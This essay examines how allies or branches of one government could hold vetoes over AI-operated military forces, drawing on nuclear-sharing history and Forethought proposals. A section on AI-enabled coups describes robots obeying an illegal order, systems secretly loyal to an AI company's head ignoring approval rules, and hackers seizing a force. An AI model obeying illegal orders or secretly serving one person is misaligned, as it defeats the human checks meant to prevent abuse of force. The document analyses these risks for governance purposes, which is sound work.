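Allies could hold real vetoes over each other's AI-operated forces if each supplied a part that the other couldn't quickly replace. A written promise to ask for consent is easier to arrange, but the country that owns the force can break it or bargain it away. Joint ownership gives several governments a say if they can agree on voting rules. NATO's plan for a jointly owned nuclear fleet failed in the 1960s partly because its members couldn't agree on them. Under any of these arrangements, a frontline state might need the force to start fighting before its allies had decided.

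### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

Britain had a written veto over the use of the first atomic bombs. On 19 August 1943 Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec to pool British and American work on the bomb, which they called Tube Alloys. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, the two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Because the United States was paying most of the production costs, Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the project and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

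The British consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan with little discussion. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, their military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009), Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, mainly discussed the proper form for the consent. Churchill initialled it on 1 July, and Wilson informed the committee three days later. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record this in two short paragraphs. Hymans points out that the consent was a blanket one, which covered Hiroshima and Nagasaki and would have covered more cities if the Americans had wanted to bomb them.

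Historians disagree about how much this consent mattered. Britain's official historians thought the country was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted. Others, including Martin Sherwin, emphasize that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and so did not want to refuse. Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as having one opinion. Anderson, the science adviser Lord Cherwell and the ambassador in Washington, Lord Halifax, all had reservations about using the bomb without more diplomacy first. Halifax went to the American secretary of war on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill refused to inform the Cabinet or the chiefs of staff fully about the project. Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister during the Potsdam conference, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

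Nobody can tell whether a British refusal would have stopped the bombing, because Churchill never considered one. In practice, he alone held the veto, and he kept the people most likely to question the bombing away from the decision. An ally that obtained a similar promise about AI-operated forces would have to decide who in its own government could consent, and who had to hear about the request first.

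### How Britain lost its clause

After the war, the British and American governments quarrelled over what they owed each other. Britain was planning its own plutonium reactors and wanted American designs. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that the "full and effective cooperation" he had promised in November 1945 covered only basic science. The Americans, in turn, needed more uranium ore. An interim arrangement of July 1946 gave each country half of the new supply, and ore piled up in Britain while the American bomb programme ran short.

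Several members of Congress, including Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were "very disturbed" by the consent clause and wanted it removed. The administration reopened talks in late 1947. On 7 January 1948 the American, British and Canadian representatives agreed on a *modus vivendi*, an interim arrangement that replaced the Quebec Agreement and dropped the consent clause.

Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, explained the result to Congress two weeks later. His *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948) describes the old clause as one that "appeared to bind this country to consult" Britain, an understatement, since the clause required consent. Lovett also reported that the United States would receive all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, and that most of Britain's stock of about 3,200 tons would leave the country. The British negotiators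 had arrived with instructions not to give up any of it, but they went home midway through the talks to consult their superiors and came back ready to agree.

Britain therefore agreed to give up its formal veto and much of its practical leverage in the same negotiation. In exchange it got a limited flow of information, which Lovett thought was "heavily loaded in our favor". In 1943 the Americans had wanted British help to finish the bomb quickly, but by 1947 they had the bomb and Britain wanted their help. A consent clause that the stronger partner dislikes will probably last only as long as the weaker partner has something to bargain with.

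It was also easy to end formally. The *modus vivendi* was a minute of a committee meeting, and Lovett's lawyers advised him that it did not need the Senate's approval. Thatcher told Parliament in 1984 that it was not a formal agreement between governments and had never been formally terminated (Hansard 1984).

Truman's spoken promise to Attlee in December 1950, which his officials later tried to withdraw, was an even weaker commitment. Notes filed with *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) show that the Americans asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own, so the two governments had different records of what the president had said.

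*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, is mainly about the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. One remedy it suggests is to share decisions about developing and deploying AI among countries, through agreements "akin to" the one signed at Quebec. The report does not set out the terms of such an agreement, and it covers AI development in general rather than an ally's drones. The comparison with Quebec is apt in one way, because an ally is most likely to get a consent clause while the leading country still needs its scientists, chips or money. The events of 1948 suggest that the ally should also try to make sure it is still needed after the agreement is signed.

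### The fleet NATO never built

In the early 1960s the United States proposed to its allies a Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would own, pay for and crew together. *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, described a plan for about 200 Polaris missiles on about 25 surface ships, probably converted cargo vessels (The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963)). Either NATO or a group of participating members would have owned the ships and missiles.

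The U.S. State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* set out the American terms, which the ambassador read to the allies in June 1962. Each ship and its missiles would have a mixed crew, for which three nationalities would be enough as long as none predominated. Keeping the missiles at sea would avoid the political problems of basing them on land and make them harder to destroy.

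A mixed crew would have made it difficult for one country to seize a ship. Allied soldiers had outnumbered the Americans at the Jupiter sites, but sailors from any one country would have been a minority on an MLF ship. A country could also have called its sailors home, and if the rest of the crew lacked their skills, the ship could not have operated until someone replaced them.

In 1964 and 1965, sailors from several NATO countries served together on an American destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, to test mixed crewing. The trial showed that a mixed crew could run a warship, but it could not show how governments would decide to fire nuclear missiles, which was the harder problem.

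The United States intended to keep a veto over firing, so Europeans would have shared the fleet's cost and crewing but still been unable to fire without American consent. If the other large participants had vetoes too, the fleet would have been even less likely to fire. Some West German politicians and American supporters of the plan hoped that a united Europe might one day decide by majority vote, without an American veto. But this would have given West Germany a part in firing nuclear weapons that the United States might not want fired, and the Soviet Union strongly opposed any such role for the Germans.

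The military case was also weak. In the same instructions, the U.S. State Department said that the allies did not urgently need the missiles and that existing American programmes could cover the targets. It told the ambassador to avoid giving the impression that the plan was American, but to make clear that Washington would not consider any other way of deploying such missiles with the allies. This suggests the plan was meant to satisfy allies who wanted a nuclear role without letting them have missiles of their own.

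France rejected the MLF and Britain disliked it. In December 1964 Johnson used the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) to tell his officials not to press the allies for a binding agreement. A later directive, among the White House's *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)*, told planners to assume that any NATO nuclear force would have no mixed-crew submarines. By then the fleet had lost most of its support, and NATO never built it.

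The allies settled for arrangements that left each country in command of its own weapons. Under the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 328*, for example, the United States assigned Poseidon submarine missiles to NATO without limiting the president's power to release them, either for NATO or on his own. The allies could help plan for those missiles but could not veto their release.

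### Radar crews who went home

Joint ownership has worked for less dangerous equipment. NATO has owned a fleet of E-3A radar aircraft since the early 1980s, based at Geilenkirchen in Germany, with crews from many member countries. The crews monitor the sky and direct other planes, but the aircraft carry no weapons.

In March 2011, Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorized the use of force in Libya. It then withdrew its personnel from the radar aircraft taking part in the operation. To compensate, it offered crews for flights over Afghanistan, which freed other allies' crews for Libya.

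Germany could refuse to take part, but it could not veto the operation, because the aircraft flew over the Mediterranean without Germans aboard. A withdrawal like this becomes a veto only if the other countries can't replace the missing crew members. Germans made up a large share of the fleet's crews, so a longer operation, or one that several countries refused to join, might have run short of people.

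An AI-operated aircraft would remove even this option, since it would have no German crew to withdraw. A country that shared ownership of such a fleet would need something else to withhold, such as a ground station or part of a cryptographic key. It would also have to decide whether it wanted to be able to stop the fleet or only to stay out of the fighting. Staying out is much easier to arrange, because its partners could carry out the mission without using its money, bases or data.

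### Shares, votes and kill switches

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) is a much more detailed proposal for joint ownership, this time of the AI itself. It describes an organization that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Its author calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

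The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the project's rules on training AI. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, although companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

According to the summary of the proposal, major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would therefore have to agree, and any four could block a decision. The United States, unlike any other founder, could block a decision by itself, because everyone else together would have less than half the votes.

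The draft treaty in the appendix would give the allies less. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but does not mention a separate majority of founders. Suppose that companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and that the count left out their shares because these carry no votes. The voting shares would then add up to 77 per cent, and the American share of the votes would be

$$\frac{52}{77} \approx 67.5\%,$$

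which is just over two-thirds. The United States could take every major decision without a single ally. This is probably an oversight, since the proposal is meant to prevent any one country from controlling the most powerful AI. But it shows how a small change in a voting rule can remove a veto that the summary appears to give.

The proposal's practical controls are stronger than the votes. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought wants both measures to protect against an American attempt to take over the project.

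If each leader could use the switches alone, every founder would have a practical veto over the data centres, however few votes it had. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, where the American government could try to disconnect the switches. The other founders would need a way to detect this and time to respond. The custodians at the Jupiter sites had the same weakness, because the people they were supposed to restrain controlled the ground around them.

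Countries outside the project might also object to an organization in which the United States has more than half the votes. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance.

These controls would apply to building and running AI in data centres, so an armed force could escape them. A drone that carries its own copy of a model does not stop when the data centre that trained the model shuts down. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI development is easier to govern than critics think because it needs expensive equipment and a lot of energy, but concedes that the trained model itself may be as intangible as they say. Allies who wanted a veto over a drone force would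 therefore need a key in the drones or in something the drones depend on.

### What each ally could withhold

The Americans controlled the warheads for the Thor missiles and the British provided the sites and launch crews, so neither could use the missiles without the other. For an AI-operated force, one ally might supply the AI system and the other the vehicles, bases and communications. Each could then prevent the force's use by withholding its part.

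The strength of this veto depends on how long the other side would need to find a substitute. The times below are rough judgements and would vary with the force and the country.

| Part | Likely provider | Effect of withholding it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system and permission to use it | Supplier | The drones cannot attack once their current permission runs out | Months or years, or days if a tested substitute is ready |
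| Targeting data from satellites and aircraft | Supplier | The drones see only what their own sensors detect | Weeks for some commercial images, years for a satellite network |
| Vehicles | Host | Nothing takes off | Days or weeks if the supplier has its own drones nearby |
| Bases and airspace | Host | The drones have nowhere to fly from legally | Days if a willing neighbour is within range, otherwise possibly never |
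| Communications | Host or a third ally | The drones follow their last orders or return to base | Hours if a satellite link is ready, months for a new ground network |

A government that expects a refusal can start arranging a substitute beforehand, so the refusal delays it only by the time it still needs to finish. For example, a supplier that needs three weeks to bring in its own drones, and quietly starts two weeks before asking for the host's consent, loses only one week if the host refuses. A host that wants a lasting veto therefore has to watch what its ally is storing nearby as well as what the agreement says.

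The AI system gives the supplier a strong key only if the host can't keep using an old copy. The drones are in the host's hangars, so its engineers could try to copy the software or remove the permission check. A permission that expires would help, particularly if separate hardware enforced it. But the host would worry that the same mechanism might let the supplier take control of the drones. It would want to inspect the mechanism, and the supplier might not want to reveal how it worked. Nuclear powers have had a similar difficulty. According to Jeffrey Ding's research, summarized in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sharing complex nuclear safety technology takes a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

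A company may hold part of the supplier's key. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) reports that the American military used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, although the company's terms forbid using it for violent purposes. The details are unconfirmed and Anthropic would not discuss them, so it isn't clear that anyone broke the terms. Terms of use are only a promise by the customer unless the company can see how the customer is using its model and can cut off access. An allied government that relied on such terms for its veto would be in an even weaker position, because it would need a foreign company to enforce them against that company's own government.

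Other parts of an AI-operated force are hard to replace, but supplying them gives an ally no veto in a crisis. Forethought expects countries that are essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, to have bargaining power because they could refuse to supply the necessary machines. Such a refusal could affect how many drones an ally has in three years, but it would not affect drones that already have their chips.

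Sharing control with allies also conflicts with guarding against a bad supplier. In its 2025 report, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, so that none of them could subvert the whole force. A host that did this could switch to another provider's AI within days if the first one cut it off. The host would be safer from sabotage and abandonment, but the supplier would lose most of its veto.

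### A drone force on the border

Suppose a frontline state hosts 500 armed drones, which an AI system flies and aims. A large ally supplies the AI. A third country, far from the border, belongs to the same alliance and would have to join a war if one began.

The host wants to be sure the drones will fight in the first hour of an invasion, but it also fears the supplier might start a war from the host's territory. The supplier wants to deter an attack without letting the host drag it into a war, and it wants the option to use the force for its own purposes. The distant ally cares most about keeping any fighting small, since it would share the burden of a war but doesn't expect to lose land.

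The allies might disagree in three situations. Enemy troops might cross the border and head for a town 15 kilometres inside it. Enemy missile launchers might fire on the host from 40 kilometres beyond the border. Or the supplier might have its own quarrel with the neighbouring country and want to strike first, against the wishes of the other two.

In the table, a promise of consent means the supplier owns and operates the whole force and has promised to ask the other two for consent. With divided components, the host owns the drones and bases, and the supplier controls the AI. The rows for joint ownership assume that the drones follow the result of the vote.

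| Arrangement | Who can stop the defence of the town | Who can stop a strike on the launchers | Who can stop the supplier's first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of consent | The supplier, or either ally if the supplier keeps its promise | The same | Either ally, but only if the supplier keeps its promise |
| Joint ownership, unanimous vote | Any of the three | Any of the three | Either ally |
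| Joint ownership, majority vote | Any two | Any two | The two allies together |
| Divided components | The supplier or the host | The supplier or the host | The host |

The promise is of little use to the host. If the supplier decides not to fight, the host's consent makes no difference, because the host can't order the drones into the air. If the supplier wants to strike first, the host can object, but the drones need no local pilots it could withhold. To stop them, it would have to block its own runways or shoot at an ally's aircraft, which would put it in Italy's position at Aviano.

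Requiring a unanimous vote to use a jointly owned force protects everyone from an unwanted war but lets the distant ally stop the defence of the town. The host would be foolish to depend on such a force. A majority vote solves this, because the host and the supplier could outvote the distant ally. But the host and the distant ally could also send the supplier's technology into battle over the supplier's objection. A powerful supplier would probably refuse to join on those terms, as the United States refused to give up its veto over the MLF. If the supplier insisted on a veto, the host would again depend on the supplier's willingness to fight.

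Dividing the components suits the host and the supplier best. The host can prevent a first strike by leaving the drones in their hangars, so it again has the advantage of needing only to refuse. The supplier can prevent a reckless attack by the host. The distant ally has no key unless it provides something the drones need, such as a satellite link, and the other two would have reason to avoid relying on that link during an invasion.

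The distant ally has a weaker claim to a key, at least over the defence of the town, because its soldiers aren't in the path of the attack and a refusal would harm the host far more than it would protect the distant ally. It has a stronger claim to a say over strikes across the border, which could spread the war to its territory. The other two could reasonably offer to consult it on those strikes and let it refuse the use of its bases and data for them.

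Some existing arrangements have parts of these designs. Nuclear sharing divides the components between allies at Kleine Brogel and the three similar bases. Arms contracts often give the country that made a weapon a veto over passing it on, which is why Poland sought Germany's approval in January 2023 before sending Ukraine its German-made Leopard 2 tanks. NATO also owns five uncrewed surveillance aircraft, based in Sicily, but they are unarmed and people on the ground fly them. Neither of Forethought's ideas has become a programme. It is unclear whether any allies have agreed on vetoes over armed autonomous systems, because governments often keep the terms of military software and basing agreements secret.

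### Would an attacker exploit the delay?

An adversary that knew about a second key would try to act before anyone could turn it. A column of vehicles moving at 30 kilometres an hour would reach the town in half an hour. In 1958, British and American leaders expected to have about forty minutes for a joint decision, and they had made the arrangements beforehand. Allies who began discussing the matter when the first vehicle crossed the border would probably not reach a decision before the town fell. The adversary could also threaten whichever keyholder seemed most reluctant. Majnemer describes the same trade-off between credibility and consensus for nuclear weapons, but here the allies would have much less time.

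The best reply is for the supplier to agree in peacetime that the drones may attack armed vehicles and aircraft that have crossed the host's border, without further approval from either government. The host could then defend itself in the first hour, while attacks beyond the border would still require both keys. Canada accepted a similar exception in 1965, and the case for it is stronger here because the host is the country under attack.

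The supplier would still be taking a risk. Patrols stray across borders, and governments dispute where some borders are. The AI might mistake a bus full of refugees for a troop carrier. A host that wanted its ally in the war could provoke a small incursion and let the drones respond. Britain's blanket consent of July 1945 is a poor model for such a permission because it had no end date and no limit on the number of bombs. The supplier could limit its consent to a strip of land and a list of vehicle types, and have it expire after a few weeks unless renewed. It could also keep the drones out of disputed border areas.

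The supplier might also want to be able to stop the drones. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI having learned to obey it. With such a switch, the force would defend the host unless the supplier intervened, so the supplier's silence would no longer count as a refusal. But the host might fear that the adversary would pressure the supplier into using the switch, or find a way to use it itself. Under one compromise, the supplier could switch off attacks in one area at a time, but would need the host's agreement to shut down the whole force.

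Advance consent does not solve the missile launcher problem. If a launcher can fire and drive away within ten minutes, a forty-minute discussion will end too late for the allies to hit it. The allies could agree beforehand that the drones may attack any launcher that has just fired at the host, up to 50 kilometres across the border, but the adversary could then move its launchers back to 60 kilometres. Each extension of the zone protects the host a little more but gives the supplier less control over whether the war spreads.

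Requiring a second government's consent before the drones could cross the border might give an adversary less reason to destroy them in a surprise attack. But the adversary would have to trust that the requirement was real, since the allies would be unlikely to let it inspect the locks. A cautious general would also plan for the possibility that both governments had already agreed.

The host will therefore probably accept the delay on its own side of the border but find it hard to accept on the other side. It could keep some missiles or drones of its own, without foreign components, to use against the launchers. The supplier could not veto their use, and the host could still draw the supplier into a war by firing them.

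## Could branches of one government hold keys against each other?

Branches of one government could hold keys against each other, but nuclear sharing is not a model for this because it divides control between states. Inside the United States, the president alone can authorize the use of a nuclear weapon. Since 1972, politicians and scholars have proposed giving someone else in Washington a key, but Congress has adopted none of their proposals. The case for a domestic key is stronger for an AI-operated force than for nuclear weapons, because a leader could use such a force against his own country without persuading any soldiers.

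### A decision for one person

A president considering a nuclear strike would normally consult the defense secretary, the head of US Strategic Command and the commanders responsible for the region. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, explains that they advise on plans and targets, and that legal experts take part from the planning stage. None of them has to agree. Once the president gives the order, the Defense Department verifies that it came from the president and sends it to the crews. The process can take only minutes. The two-person rule applies to the crews and doesn't limit the president's decision. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, called the president's authority "unfettered" and wanted to reorganize the chain of command.

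The law of war binds the officers who receive a president's order to use nuclear weapons, so in principle they could refuse an illegal one. But they would have only minutes to judge an order from the only person entitled to give it. Near the end of Nixon's presidency, when people around him doubted his mental state, Defense Secretary Schlesinger and Secretary of State Kissinger stepped in to make sure he did not order a nuclear attack in haste. Whitlark describes their legal authority for this as questionable, and later secretaries might not take the same risk.

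American policy on AI in nuclear forces leaves the president's authority intact. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use. Congress had used similar language in its defence act for 2025. The promise should keep a machine from launching a weapon by itself, but it gives the humans in the loop no right to refuse.

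In the opening speech at a November 1985 conference, Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the president had promised to consult NATO allies before using nuclear weapons in Europe but had no such arrangement with Congress. Frye thought it ironic that foreigners had the kind of check on the president that the Constitution's framers had wanted for Americans. The Federation of American Scientists published an edited transcript of the conference as *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986).

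### Proposals for another American key

Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, wanted Congress to control the decision to use nuclear weapons first. In *Common Ground*, Stone (1984) accepted that the president had to be able to answer a nuclear attack at once. But under his proposal, if the United States was fighting a conventional war abroad that Congress had not declared, the president would need majority approval from a Nuclear Planning Committee of congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons.

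Stone thought there would be time for this. The short-range weapons in Europe took hours to release, and a deputy secretary of state had testified in 1973 that an enemy would not overrun them within two days. Stone also had a precedent from 1775, when the Continental Congress made George Washington commander-in-chief and told him to obey its orders or those of a committee it appointed. But in 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against Senator William Fulbright's amendment, which would have required explicit authorization from Congress for first use in an undeclared war.

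Critics said a committee would weaken deterrence. According to Frye, the Defense Department's general counsel claimed that formal consultation with Congress would threaten NATO's ability to deter the Soviet Union. Frye saw no reason why congressional leaders would cause more delay than the allies the president had already promised to consult. Other critics wanted a stricter check than Stone's plan. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *President Isn’t Empowered to Use Nukes First* argued that the Constitution gave the power to declare war to Congress as a whole, so a small committee had no more right than one person to put the nation at risk.

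A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would enforce this by barring the government from spending money on an unauthorized strike. It would also give a key to the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who would have to confirm to the president that an enemy had already used nuclear weapons before he could launch without Congress's authorization. Under the 2017 version, the president would have determined this himself. Read strictly, the new requirement would prevent a launch on warning, because the two officials could not confirm a nuclear strike that had not yet happened.

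The bill has made little progress. A hearing in November 2017 was the first of its kind in four decades, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reported afterwards that the bill lacked the bipartisan support it needed. The 2019 version had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate. Markey and Lieu introduced the bill again in April 2023, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023). Markey introduced the current Senate bill on 22 January 2025 with six co-sponsors, and it went to the Foreign Relations Committee. Lieu introduced the House bill the next day. It was still in committee in May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a website that tracks legislation.

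Whitlark's main objection is that 535 legislators cannot decide quickly or keep a secret. She also doubts that such a divided Congress would authorize a nuclear strike even with unlimited time, and thinks enemies would exploit this. Congress's reluctance would be a serious defect to someone who wants to keep the threat of first use, but close to the purpose of the bill to someone who wants to end that threat.

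Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman would keep the decision within the executive branch. Their *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017) proposed that a first strike should need two certificates. The defense secretary or a designee would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. Neither would be necessary if the country was under attack. Betts and Waxman hoped that this would restrain a rash president, expose a false order from a hacker, and keep reluctant officers from disobeying a president's lawful order.

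Whitlark thinks even two certificates could cause a dangerous delay. The proposal would also apparently require a defense secretary to certify an order that he or she thought genuine but mad, leaving a lawyer's opinion about legality as the only remaining check. Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 that seems to take up part of the idea. If the machine-written summary in congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025) is accurate, the bill would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders that the president's decision was valid and legal, except for launch on warning.

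These proposals all rely on people rather than on a new lock on the weapons. Stone expected a law against first use to make a president hesitate, and thought officers who had sworn to uphold the Constitution might not carry out an order that violated it. Betts and Waxman wanted to put such a refusal "on firm legal footing", but an AI-operated force might have nobody left to refuse.

### Coups without soldiers

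Someone who wants to seize power by force today has to persuade soldiers to help. In mature democracies this rarely works, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and partly because they expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A battalion that joins a coup alone may have to fight the rest of the army. The Turkish officers who rebelled in 2016 had F-16s and tanker aircraft, but too few of their colleagues joined them.

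In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought describes how automation could remove this obstacle. In one scenario, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because it fears a rival. The head of state insists that they obey him, since he is the commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, and some of the robots later obey an illegal order. The head of state would not need to control the whole army this way, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

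Forethought proposes a rule that no single person may control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A government could follow it by splitting the force among many commanders in the normal hierarchy, or by requiring several senior officials to approve orders, possibly with a veto for judges.

A plotter can choose whom to recruit when many commanders share a force, but needs every official whose approval is required. Suppose that 50 commanders share the force, that any five of them control enough machines for a coup, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join. The chance that at least five are willing is about 57 per cent. If every large operation instead needs the approval of three particular officials, each with the same independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that all three are willing is one in a thousand.

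Splitting the force is safer than this suggests, because the plotter has to find his five commanders without alerting the other commanders, who would still have their own machines and could resist. The three officials are safer only if the plotter didn't choose them. A president who appointed all three for their loyalty would have a much better than one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding.

Neither arrangement offers much protection against a hidden flaw in the software. Forethought also worries that the head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to him, or that hackers could take over a force even if its official chain of command was sound. Secretly loyal machines could ignore the approval rule when he told them to, and only a lock in separate hardware would stop them.

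Forethought would also like autonomous military systems to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists they are legal. This could replace part of the check that soldiers provided. But it is not a key, because no other authority holds it, and whoever trains the software decides what it will refuse. Officers may also dislike a weapon that rejects orders on legal grounds, and a leader with good AI advisers could write a justification that the system would accept.

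A key meant to prevent coups can avoid the main objection to the nuclear proposals, which is that delay weakens deterrence. The law could let the force fight abroad on the president's order alone and require another approval only for operations at home. A foreign enemy would gain little from that delay. The law would need an exception for an invasion, and a plotter might stage an emergency to use it. The exception could therefore cover only the area near the fighting and lapse within hours unless another keyholder confirmed it.

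### What the American Constitution allows

The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. It gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and pay for the forces, and to make rules for their "Government and Regulation". *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum by Mulligan (2017), shows that the courts have done little to settle where the president's power ends and Congress's begins.

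Lawyers usually start with a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them working during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he is doing, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. A president who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict. If a law required a judge's approval to use AI-operated forces in an American city, a president who sent them in without that approval would be in the weakest position.

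Many lawyers agree that the president has some powers that Congress cannot limit, and that Congress cannot send orders directly to officers in the field. They disagree about whether Congress can restrict the use of weapons. Robert Turner compared banning the use of a weapon already in the arsenal to passing a law that moves a particular unit from one hill to another. Allan Ides thought that Congress's power to raise and regulate forces included the power to decide their general uses. Stephen Carter held an intermediate position, described in DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, that the president may use nuclear weapons even against a conventional attack, but Congress may restrict this.

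Court rulings somewhat favour Congress. Mulligan found no case of a court striking down a statute for intruding on the president's exclusive power over military operations. In cases from the naval war with France in the 1790s to the war against al-Qaeda, the Supreme Court held the executive to limits that Congress had set. Those limits concerned which ships the navy could seize and how the government could detain or try prisoners, so the rulings are only indirect evidence about weapons. The president's position is also stronger when he is repelling an attack.

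Congress would therefore have its strongest case if it acted before the force existed. It could refuse to pay for any armed machine that lacked a lock requiring another authority's approval. Its case would be weaker if it paid for machines without locks and then tried to restrict which missions the president could give them. The Markey bill also relies on Congress's power over spending, but the country has already bought the missiles and pays the crews anyway, so barring expenditure on a strike would not deprive the president of anything he needed to order one.

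Congress would have trouble giving the key to one of its own committees. In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let either house of Congress cancel the executive branch's decision to let a particular immigrant stay. The Court ruled that an act of this kind, which changes people's legal rights, has to pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto, and a committee's vote meets neither requirement.

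The lawyers at the 1985 conference disagreed about whether *Chadha* ruled out Stone's committee. Ides, who thought the plan constitutional, described it as a ban on first use that Congress would pass in the ordinary way, combined with authority for the committee to lift it. Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House of Representatives, argued that *Chadha* did not cover many areas of foreign policy in which Congress and the president share power. William Banks agreed, and argued in *First use of nuclear weapons* (1986) that the ruling did not prevent the committee from having this role. John Norton Moore thought the delegation to a committee unconstitutional. Carter believed that one whole house could vote to halt a conflict but that no smaller body could.

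Despite Ides's ingenious argument, a committee that lifts a ban is still changing what the law permits without passing a bill. The same objection would apply to a committee with a key to an AI-operated force. Congress could avoid it by authorizing the force for one year at a time, with a lock that disabled the weapons unless a new law renewed the authorization. The president could not veto a lapse, because a lapse requires no bill. But a dispute over something else in the budget could block the renewal and disable part of the country's defences.

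Judges are unlikely to want a key that would require them to approve air strikes in minutes. American courts usually avoid disputes between Congress and the president about military operations, even when they have months to hear arguments. Members of Congress sued President Clinton over the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. In 2003 another court ruled that a challenge to the law authorizing war in Iraq was premature and dismissed it.

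Judges would find it more familiar to approve the use of force at home, since they already issue warrants before the police search a house. A statute could limit a judge to a narrow question, such as whether the law allows armed machines in a certain city for a certain week, and let the president decide whether sending them is wise. The president would still argue that a judge who could stop a deployment had joined the chain of command. No court has decided a case like this.

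Britain handles the problem with fewer formal rules. According to War on the Rocks, parliamentary governments such as those of Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel tend to expect a collective decision on nuclear weapons, even where the prime minister could legally decide alone. British ministers have their own standing in Parliament and can force out a prime minister who has lost their support. An American president chooses his cabinet and can dismiss its members. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet replace a president who is unable to do his job, but it doesn't let them review one of his orders.

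British practice works as a check on the prime minister only if ministers know what is happening, and a prime minister who expects resistance can consult fewer people. Churchill consented to the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 without fully informing his Cabinet, and in 1983 Thatcher secretly discussed control of the cruise missiles with four colleagues.

### What makes a domestic key real

Britain's key to the Thor missiles was strong because Washington could not dismiss the British officer who held it, he received his orders through a separate British channel, and the launch crews were British. Similarly, a domestic keyholder must be safe from dismissal by the person he is supposed to check, have his own information, and control something the force cannot operate without.

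| Keyholder | Can the president remove it? | Where its information comes from | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary | Yes, at once | The same commanders and AI systems that inform the president | A certificate, or a code if the law gives him one |
| Legislative committee | No | Mostly the executive branch, unless it has its own experts | Money, slowly, or part of a code |
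| Court | No | Whatever the parties file | A legal order, or part of a code |
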